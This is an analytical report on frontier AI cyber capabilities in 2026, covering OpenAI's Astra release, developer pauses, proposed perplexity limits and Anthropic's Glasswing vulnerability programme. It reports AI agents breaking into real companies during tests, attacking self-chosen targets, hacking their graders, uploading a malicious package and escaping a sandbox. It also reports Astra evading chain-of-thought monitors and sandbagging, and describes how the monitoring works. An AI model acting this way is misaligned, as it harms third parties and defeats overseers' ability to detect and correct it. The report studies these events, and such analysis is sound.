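| Conner's proposal | The executive branch, temporarily | Conner set no threshold but wanted disclosure and review by a court |

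Anthropic's standard would almost certainly have protected Fable 5 in June, since the government would have needed to prove that a jailbreak for finding minor flaws threatened a catastrophe. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The word "imminent" is especially hard to apply to cyber skills. Before a launch, no attacker has used the model, so officials would have to predict an attack from test results, and a judge could reasonably find that too speculative. Conner's approach would let officials act on weaker evidence, but a company could lose weeks of sales before a court decided the officials were wrong.

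## July to December 2026: break-ins during tests, and models held back

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model host Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real systems during tests. OpenAI held back its next model, Astra, for several weeks that summer, and Anthropic announced a delay of its own in November.

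### Tests that reached real systems

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced that it had contained the AI agent responsible, a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. About a week later, OpenAI said that the agent came from its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened and has since deactivated the unreleased model.

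OpenAI had been running the models on ExploitGym, the exploit-building test, and had reduced their refusals for it. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products were also off during the test.

Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that in September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a swarm of agents that attacked targets they chose themselves and tried to hack the program that graded them. Developers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. If a tester gives a model a copy of the hotel's booking program and asks for an exploit, breaking into a computer that holds the answer might be easier for the model than working out the exploit.

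After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems, Axios reported. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code.

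The mistake was Anthropic's, and a model that believes it is in a simulation has a fair excuse for attacking the systems it finds there. Anthropic only partly accepted this excuse, because it judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

Meta confirmed one break-in, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google's models entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026). Four developers disclosed such cases within about two months, so one company's carelessness cannot explain them all. Testing methods that were safe enough for weaker models were probably no longer adequate.

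### A danger without a malicious user

Invitation lists and identity checks control who can use a model. They would not have prevented these break-ins, because nobody with bad intentions took part. OpenAI's model helped break into another company even though it had not been released to anyone.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two routes to severe harm. One is misuse, in which an attacker gets the model to help. The other is unauthorised action, in which the model causes the harm itself while doing something a legitimate user or tester asked for. Developers have to guard against unauthorised action as soon as they start training and testing a capable model, well before they decide whom to invite to use it.

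OpenAI had foreseen the danger in its 2025 framework, but in February it narrowed the rule on internal use and monitored its staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex only after the fact. The Hugging Face attack took a week to discover, which shows the weakness of monitoring after the fact.

The break-ins also exposed a conflict in how developers measure cyber skill. Testers switch off a model's safeguards and give it difficult targets to learn the worst it can do, but those conditions also make it most likely to do damage if it reaches a real network. OpenAI concluded from later tests that its normal safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That should reassure customers, but testers still need a strong barrier around a model whose refusals they have weakened.

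### Astra from warning to release

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August, and announced the next day, that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of the company's two cyber thresholds. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection of the model's parameters against theft.

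OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber concerns. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it, but withdrew the promise in February. It reasoned that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

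On 18 August, OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it had stopped research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided case by case which could resume. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, often with tools, and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

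It also described a new monitoring system. Probes run at every token and pass suspicious activity to slower, more thorough automated reviewers. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the activity seems to break a critical security boundary, staff should stop the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour is much better than a week, but an agent can still do a great deal in that time. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

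OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, and on 3 September it released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra. It limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of "alpha testers", who protect critical infrastructure. According to Forlini, the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The company planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, its tier for verified defenders.

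### The evidence for the Critical rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had exploited 21 of the 41 flaws in Chrome's engine. Details of these flaws were already public, so OpenAI worried that Astra might have reproduced some solutions from its training data (contamination) instead of working them out.

OpenAI therefore built its own version of the test from 20 newer serious flaws in the same engine, which had become public between June and August 2026. OpenAI reported that Astra took control of the engine much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far fewer tokens. During this test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. The zero-days are the best evidence against the explanation that Astra was relying on memory, because they had no published solution to remember.

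Both tests concern a single piece of software, whereas the Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI asked security experts to test Astra more widely. It found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and combined them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

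This is strong evidence of skill at attacking protected software. Concluding that Astra could do the same to many systems still requires some extrapolation from one browser and one operating system. The rating also requires that the model do this "without human intervention", and OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how much guidance the experts gave. But a company gains little, except perhaps publicity, by overstating a danger that obliges it to add safeguards. It makes sense to apply the stricter rules when the remaining doubt is about how many systems a model could break into.

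Astra was not necessarily the first model with such skills. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview had combined four flaws to escape a browser's sandboxes, and in June it placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber-risk tiers. The companies' scales measure different things, so the "Critical" rating is mainly useful for comparing Astra with earlier OpenAI models.

### Safeguards against users and against the model

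OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better. Astra refused 91.5% of a test set of disallowed cyber requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but persistent attackers can try more than once. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight would have about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since one good defence may stop many similar jailbreaks. A result of 91.5% would be poor if refusals were the only protection, but OpenAI also runs safeguard classifiers around the model and applies a stricter limit to accounts that it considers risky.

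OpenAI tested for unauthorised action by adding honeypots to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. These were decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked one of the model's actions, and Astra never used a misconfigured setting that would have let it bypass the reviewer.

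These results are encouraging, but OpenAI built the honeypot test around an attack it already knew about, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of shortcut and still take another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives broader evidence. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a considerable improvement, though much smaller than the drop from 56% to zero.

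The most worrying finding about Astra, also in the overview, is that it is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Astra can control this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately underperform on a test, the monitors did not detect this. Astra could also sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage that OpenAI had asked for.

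OpenAI pointed out that most of this evidence came from tests in which it had told Astra to evade the monitors, and that the model otherwise broke fewer rules than before. But monitoring is supposed to catch cases where training has failed. If a model behaves better but is harder to monitor, its developer has to rely more on that good behaviour and is less likely to notice if it stops.

The new safeguards meant more interruptions for ordinary users. OpenAI put monitors on all public use of Astra with tools. In ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, users may have to review an action before a flagged task can continue. In the developer interface, the task stops. OpenAI warned that this could affect long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

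### How much the threshold changed

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. The framework's defenders can point out that the Critical threshold had practical effects, since OpenAI explicitly tied safeguards to the possible rating. Before 7 August, the new monitoring covered training and tests with tools. Because of the possible rating, OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to all work with the model. It also limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities, even though, as Forlini noted, it sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. These measures cost money and slowed research.

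There is also a good case that the threshold changed little. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stressed that most research, product work and deployment continued throughout. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to help with exploits, three days after its warning about Astra. When it finally rated Astra Critical, it said in the same post that the safeguards were good enough for release.

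The two-week pause in training, the most visible sign of restraint, may not have had much to do with the threshold either. An attack on another company would have been a strong reason to improve security even if OpenAI had never written a framework. OpenAI's accounts of the pause differ somewhat. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quoted the company as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", while a spokesperson told Forlini on 1 September that "everything was paused after Hugging Face".

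The framework did not require a long wait either. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides what is adequate. It said that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra for the most dangerous work, but its announcement set no pass mark, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would still have released Astra if the model had refused 85% of the jailbreak requests instead of 91.5%.

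The number of days is therefore weak evidence for either view. OpenAI had been improving its cyber safeguards since February and could perhaps have finished the remaining work in a month, but a company eager to launch could also have declared the work finished. The threshold probably affected Astra's safeguards more than its public release date.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an agent escaped from one of OpenAI's training sandboxes in September, and that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. The new isolation did not prevent the escape, but OpenAI was willing to pause work again.

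### What outsiders could check

Most of the evidence about Astra came from OpenAI, but some of it was easier to check than the rest.

| What OpenAI reported | What people outside the company could check |
|---|---|
| A perfect score on ExploitBench | Outside researchers designed the test, so testers with advanced access to Astra could repeat it |
| Better results on 20 newer flaws | The flaws are public, but the test is OpenAI's own |
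| Two zero-days | The software's maintainers can confirm them after OpenAI reports them |
| Refusal of 91.5% of disallowed requests | Users can try to jailbreak the released model, but need OpenAI's test set to reproduce the figure |
| Paused and restarted training | Only people with access to OpenAI's internal records can confirm it |
| Safeguards good enough for release | Outside testers can look for failures, but OpenAI sets the standard |

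On 7 August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities. It did not report their findings in its announcement of 1 September or its safety overview two days later, and referred readers to the system card for details. It also did not name the alpha testers, so outsiders could not easily ask them what they had seen.

OpenAI published some facts that hurt its own case, such as Astra's success at evading monitors. This makes its account more credible, but readers still depend on what the company decides to publish. Amodei acknowledged the same problem at Anthropic, whose model reports run to hundreds of pages. In a passage Ball quoted, he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

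The Hugging Face attack is the exception, because the victim discovered it and announced it first. Outsiders are much less likely to learn of a failed attack, or of an agent that escapes a sandbox without reaching anyone else's network, unless the developer tells them.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was also holding back a new model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the company would delay the model's public release by six weeks and limit its own employees' use of it. Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

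He said that without better safeguards, criminals would be more likely to misuse the model, and the model would be more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models needed. It had also delayed full internal use of a frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

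The limit on employees is the more unusual step. A developer that delays only the public release loses some sales but little of its technical lead, because it can still use the model to write code and speed up its research. If it also restricts internal use, it gives up part of that lead. The restriction is a sensible response to the summer's break-ins, which happened during developers' tests rather than customer use.

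Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described the step as a delay to training. The passages that CyberScoop quoted concern release and internal use, but Anthropic was also planning an experiment in which it would wait two weeks before using a new frontier model to help train later ones. This would give staff some time to notice a problem before the model could pass it on.

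Amodei presented the delays as an example for other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He hoped that showing responsible practices were possible would press competitors to follow. Because he did not want to rely on example alone, he also suggested a law that would let a federal centre decide when a developer must pause training. He preferred such pauses to limits on computing power because pauses reward companies for developing better safeguards.

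This differs from Anthropic's position in February, when it dropped its promise to pause. The two are compatible if the company is willing to wait a few weeks alone but not much longer. Anthropic still fears falling behind, but a competitor would probably not gain a lasting advantage in six weeks.

Anthropic has done more to let outsiders check its conduct. In September, it offered outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). By November, it had brought in the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture and METR, which tests how well AI models can work on their own. According to CyberScoop, these evaluators have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models.

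Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* calls for such evaluators to verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research is done by AI. For this work, Anthropic planned to give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, including to its internal processes, systems and data.

People with this access could confirm things an outside tester cannot, such as whether the company really limited its employees' use of a model for six weeks. They could also see failures that never reached the public. But Anthropic chose the evaluators, and Accenture does business with AI developers, including OpenAI. The value of the evaluators' work depends heavily on whether they can publish an unwelcome finding without the company's permission.

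OpenAI has taken a first step in the same direction with a pilot project "towards embedded evaluations" with Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Apollo Research announced the pilot on the web page for its *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

### A shared limit measured by perplexity

On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading developers agree on limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that the companies must restrict how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

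Constantin reported that Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. They said OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". But they did not say who would check that companies obeyed the rules, or what would happen to a company that broke them.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety standards but named no number that would trigger a pause, according to The Rundown AI. On 22 November, he proposed perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Stanciuc (2026) reported the proposal the next day in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

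To measure perplexity, a developer gives the model text that it has not seen in training and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Suppose the model reads three tokens and gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The developer takes the natural logarithm of each probability, reverses the sign and averages the results:

(0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39

This average is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Here it is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower number means better predictions.

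Developers take this measurement after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI tests on a collection of its internal source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's log-perplexity as about 0.99, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7.

Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would promise not to train past a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike ExploitBench, loss doesn't run out of difficult questions, and it captures progress from better training methods, which a limit on computing power alone would miss. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, made the second point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase.

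Mowshowitz supported publishing the figures but saw problems with comparing them. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and a model that divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens has to predict more at each step, so its loss per token may be higher even if it predicts the whole text equally well. Other companies also cannot repeat OpenAI's measurement, because it uses code that only OpenAI has. If everyone used a public text instead, models might learn it in training.

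### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to collaborate and called loss an excellent research tool. He wanted to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

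The most important problem with a limit on loss is that loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

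The record of OpenAI's models on cyber tasks supports this objection. Mowshowitz read OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet the success rate of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag puzzles nearly tripled between August and November 2025, shortly before GPT-5.2 came out. A limit on perplexity would probably have missed this improvement, which led OpenAI to warn in December about its future models.

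Kaplan also thought that companies could easily cheat. A developer might stay under the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse without making the finished model any weaker. Outside evaluators with access to training records might catch this, but Altman and Brockman had not proposed who would check.

Kaplan's third objection was that a limit on pretraining, meant to keep models under control, would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) added another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies would use the waiting time to find better training methods. Their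 models could then improve very quickly once the limit rose.

These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but Pachocki's plan combined loss with other measurements. Kaplan suggested that these could include the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Skill at evading monitoring is the most relevant of the three to the summer's break-ins. It is also close to what Altman and Brockman thought the first limit should depend on, which was whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI had already reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Altman and Brockman did not say how much harder a model would have to become before a company must stop.

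## April to December 2026: what early access did for defenders and attackers

Staged access works for cybersecurity if defenders fix important flaws before attackers gain similar ability. For Project Glasswing, someone has to find each flaw, check it, report it, write a fix and get users to install it before people who would misuse a model like Claude Mythos Preview can get one. Glasswing's members did very well at finding flaws, but progress on the later steps was slower, and outsiders can see only part of it.

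### A surge in discoveries

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their software. Most partners had found hundreds each. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

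Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in public records for 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the numbers to grow further, because flaws often enter public records some time after they are discovered. This delay also means that the April figure probably includes flaws that organisations had found earlier by other means.

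A better model is only one possible cause of such a rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company behind the hotel booking program spends $10,000 a month on a model that finds one serious flaw per $1,000, or ten a month. If free credits let it use $36,000 worth of the same model in a month, it finds 36 flaws, an increase of 260%. It would also find 36 if it spent $18,000 on a new model that finds twice as many flaws per dollar. Anyone who wants to know how much the model improved therefore also needs to know how much computing the company used.

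Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's Daybreak added to the total investment, on top of the free credits from Anthropic's Glasswing. Palo Alto Networks, one of the partners, said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it was describing models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The cause matters a great deal to the argument for restricting access, though it makes little difference to a company that has just learned of a serious flaw. If an older, public model could have found most of these flaws with the same budget, then well-funded attackers could have found them too, and keeping Mythos Preview from the public gave less protection than one would infer from the numbers.

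The model also overstated how serious its discoveries were. Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May it had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Even allowing for these inflated ratings, the scan probably found thousands of serious flaws.

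### Why the ledger shows so few fixes

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has followed Glasswing's results since April. His main source is Anthropic's ledger, the public list of hashes for flaws the company has reported or plans to report. His article for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reviews the ledger as of 2 November.

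The ledger then had 7,349 entries. Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn 419, and it had yet to report another 193. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, that left 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and 217 that it had marked as fixed. The fixed share of everything reported was therefore:

217 / (217 + 4,866) = 4.3%

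Poireault also wrote that the 217 fixes were less than 0.5% of all 37,966 candidates. The correct figure is 0.57%, and the comparison is unfair because nobody had yet checked most of the candidates, and maintainers cannot fix what they have not heard about.

The 4.3% figure is also too low as a measure of Glasswing. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's dashboard, which summarises the same work, gave a higher figure. The dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws, and maintainers had released fixes for 629 of them, or 12.4%. The two counts have grown at very different rates.

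| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported but not marked fixed, in the ledger | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed, in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Fix released, on the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

VulnCheck emphasised that the ledger showed only 15 new fixes in two months, but the dashboard showed 208. Garrity had noticed the mismatch in September and took it as a sign that Anthropic was not reviewing its data carefully. That criticism is reasonable, but it also makes the ledger's 217 a poor basis for calling the programme a failure, particularly as VulnCheck itself had traced 442 publicly recorded vulnerabilities to Anthropic.

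Neither count includes what the partners fixed in their own products. KIberblick explains that when Microsoft or Cisco repairs a flaw it found in its own software, the fix doesn't appear in Anthropic's ledger. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox outnumber all the fixes marked in the ledger. A company can also repair its own code faster than Anthropic can get a volunteer to repair someone else's. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its code scanner had used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

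Both counts are too generous in one respect, though. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, but acknowledges that many users may not have installed it.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment on VulnCheck's review when the article appeared, but it had explained a similar shortfall in May, when maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and suspected "something fishy about the data".

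Anthropic gave three reasons. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days its policy allows them. Some had fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably didn't know about some fixes. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic added that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but this average can only cover flaws maintainers had already fixed, which were probably the easier ones.

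The first reason was good in May but weaker by November. On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without a public report, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. But the first reason still applied to newer reports. More than half of the reported flaws had entered the ledger since early September, so many maintainers probably still had time left.

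The dashboard offers some support for this explanation. According to Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list for security researchers, it showed 97 fixes for 1,596 reports on 22 May, or 6%. By November the share of reports with fixes had doubled, although the number of reports had more than tripled.

### The queue before the report

Most candidates never reached a maintainer. Anthropic normally sends each candidate first to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. If they did all of that work after April, they reviewed about 900 a month. At that rate, the roughly 28,000 candidates that nobody had reviewed or reported would take more than two and a half years. Anthropic sends the flaws that look most serious first, so the worst should be reviewed sooner.

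Anthropic has tried to bypass the queue for human review. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's human reviewers as the bottleneck and offers to scan projects whose maintainers ask for it. By early November, the company had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the usual outside check. Maintainers must then sort real flaws from false alarms themselves, and they already have too much of this work. Curl's maintainers had so many reports from all sources that since 26 October they have accepted low- and medium-severity ones only in public, which leaves no private period for fixing those flaws before disclosure.

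Checking each flaw before reporting it seems to help. KIberblick, which runs its own small scanner, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects. KIberblick has an interest in the comparison, and a method that works for 120 flaws may not work for 38,000.

AI could also write the fixes, but not yet reliably. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, describes a test in which security researchers at the password company 1Password asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. Both models had the reduced safeguards available to verified defenders. The researchers counted a fix as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate, often closing only some of the routes to a flaw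 or adding code that passed the tests without removing the cause. These six flaws were harder than most, so the models probably do better on ordinary ones, but an engineer who knows the program still has to check the result.

Other people may find a flaw while it waits in the queue. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings, so the jump in duplicates, from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, is weak evidence of how often outsiders found the same flaws. VulnCheck appears to have misread the jump when it later argued that it showed outside rediscovery on a larger scale. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but it has published no rate.

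### How much of the head start is left

Under the policy Anthropic used in 2026, a maintainer has 90 days after receiving a report to fix the flaw. If the maintainer fixes it in that time, Anthropic waits about 45 more days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. The whole process can therefore take about 135 days, and it starts only after the human checks.

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast rival Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between 2 December 2026 and 2 June 2027. The table shows how three reports fit into that period. The last report falls under new rules that Anthropic will apply from January.

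| When the maintainer receives the report | Deadline for a fix | Latest normal date for the details |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026, when Glasswing started | 6 July 2026 | 20 August 2026 |
| 2 November 2026 | 31 January 2027 | 17 March 2027 |
| 1 January 2027, for a serious flaw | 31 January 2027 | 2 March 2027 |

A flaw that Anthropic reported on the first day could go through the whole process with more than three months to spare. A flaw reported in November could get through in time if the late end of the forecast is right, but not if the early end is.

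By 5 December 2026, defenders had used 242 days of their head start. The forecast's early date had passed three days before, and its late date was 179 days away. The first members had either used up their head start or still had a little over two-fifths of it, depending on which date is closer to the truth. The 150 organisations that joined in June had a head start eight weeks shorter.

Anthropic has concluded that the old disclosure periods are too long. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time for a fix to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, starting with reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. It also cuts the wait after a fix to 30 days. The longest normal process for a serious flaw therefore falls from 135 days to 60. Flaws that are hard to repair quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure,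 can get a separate schedule, and the new periods do not apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed.

The argument for this change is that keeping a flaw secret for 90 days made sense only while others were unlikely to find it. If an attacker's model can find it next month, secrecy mostly leaves users uninformed. But a shorter deadline does not give volunteer maintainers more time to write fixes. If they miss it as often as they have missed the old one, Anthropic will have to choose between extending the deadline and publishing details of flaws that attackers can still use. It will face that choice soon, because it plans to start publishing the overdue reports of serious flaws on 1 January, within the period when it expects rival models to arrive.

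### When other models caught up

Other American developers caught up sooner than Anthropic had forecast. On 23 June, 11 weeks after Glasswing began, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Three days later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and by early September it had released Astra, which solved the whole benchmark.

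These models did not end the defenders' head start, because OpenAI restricted who could use their most dangerous skills. An attacker who wants similar abilities without supervision needs a model without such limits, most obviously an open-weight one.

Open-weight models were a few months behind the frontier in cyber skills. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that this Chinese open-weight model, released on 16 June, had cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6 from February. That fits the lag of four to seven months reported in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which also covered DeepSeek V4-Pro. Price matters too, because attackers can run a cheaper model more times on the same budget. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2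 at about half that of leading American models.

On 14 August, Z.ai announced that its next model, GLM-5.3, had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, above Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. The result worried the company enough that it delayed publishing the parameters for two weeks and let only selected security partners use the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the parameters under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. On that schedule, the public could download GLM-5.3 less than five months after Glasswing began.

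The CyberGym score does not show that GLM-5.3 was as dangerous as Mythos Preview. In the test, a model receives a description of a known flaw and must make the program crash. It does not have to find unknown flaws or build a complete exploit. Epoch AI also considers the test too close to solved to distinguish the best models. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in building exploits, and the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed none on ExploitBench.

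AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail leading ones by four to seven months gives a rough forecast of March to June 2027 for that harder skill. This counts from around November 2026, when an ordinary leading model would have reached Mythos Preview's level, because Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Counting from 7 April instead gives August to November 2026. Epoch AI's estimate is uncertain, and Z.ai has shown that a company can get there sooner by training for cyber tasks. Still, the later range fits the available exploit results better, and it would leave defenders some time.

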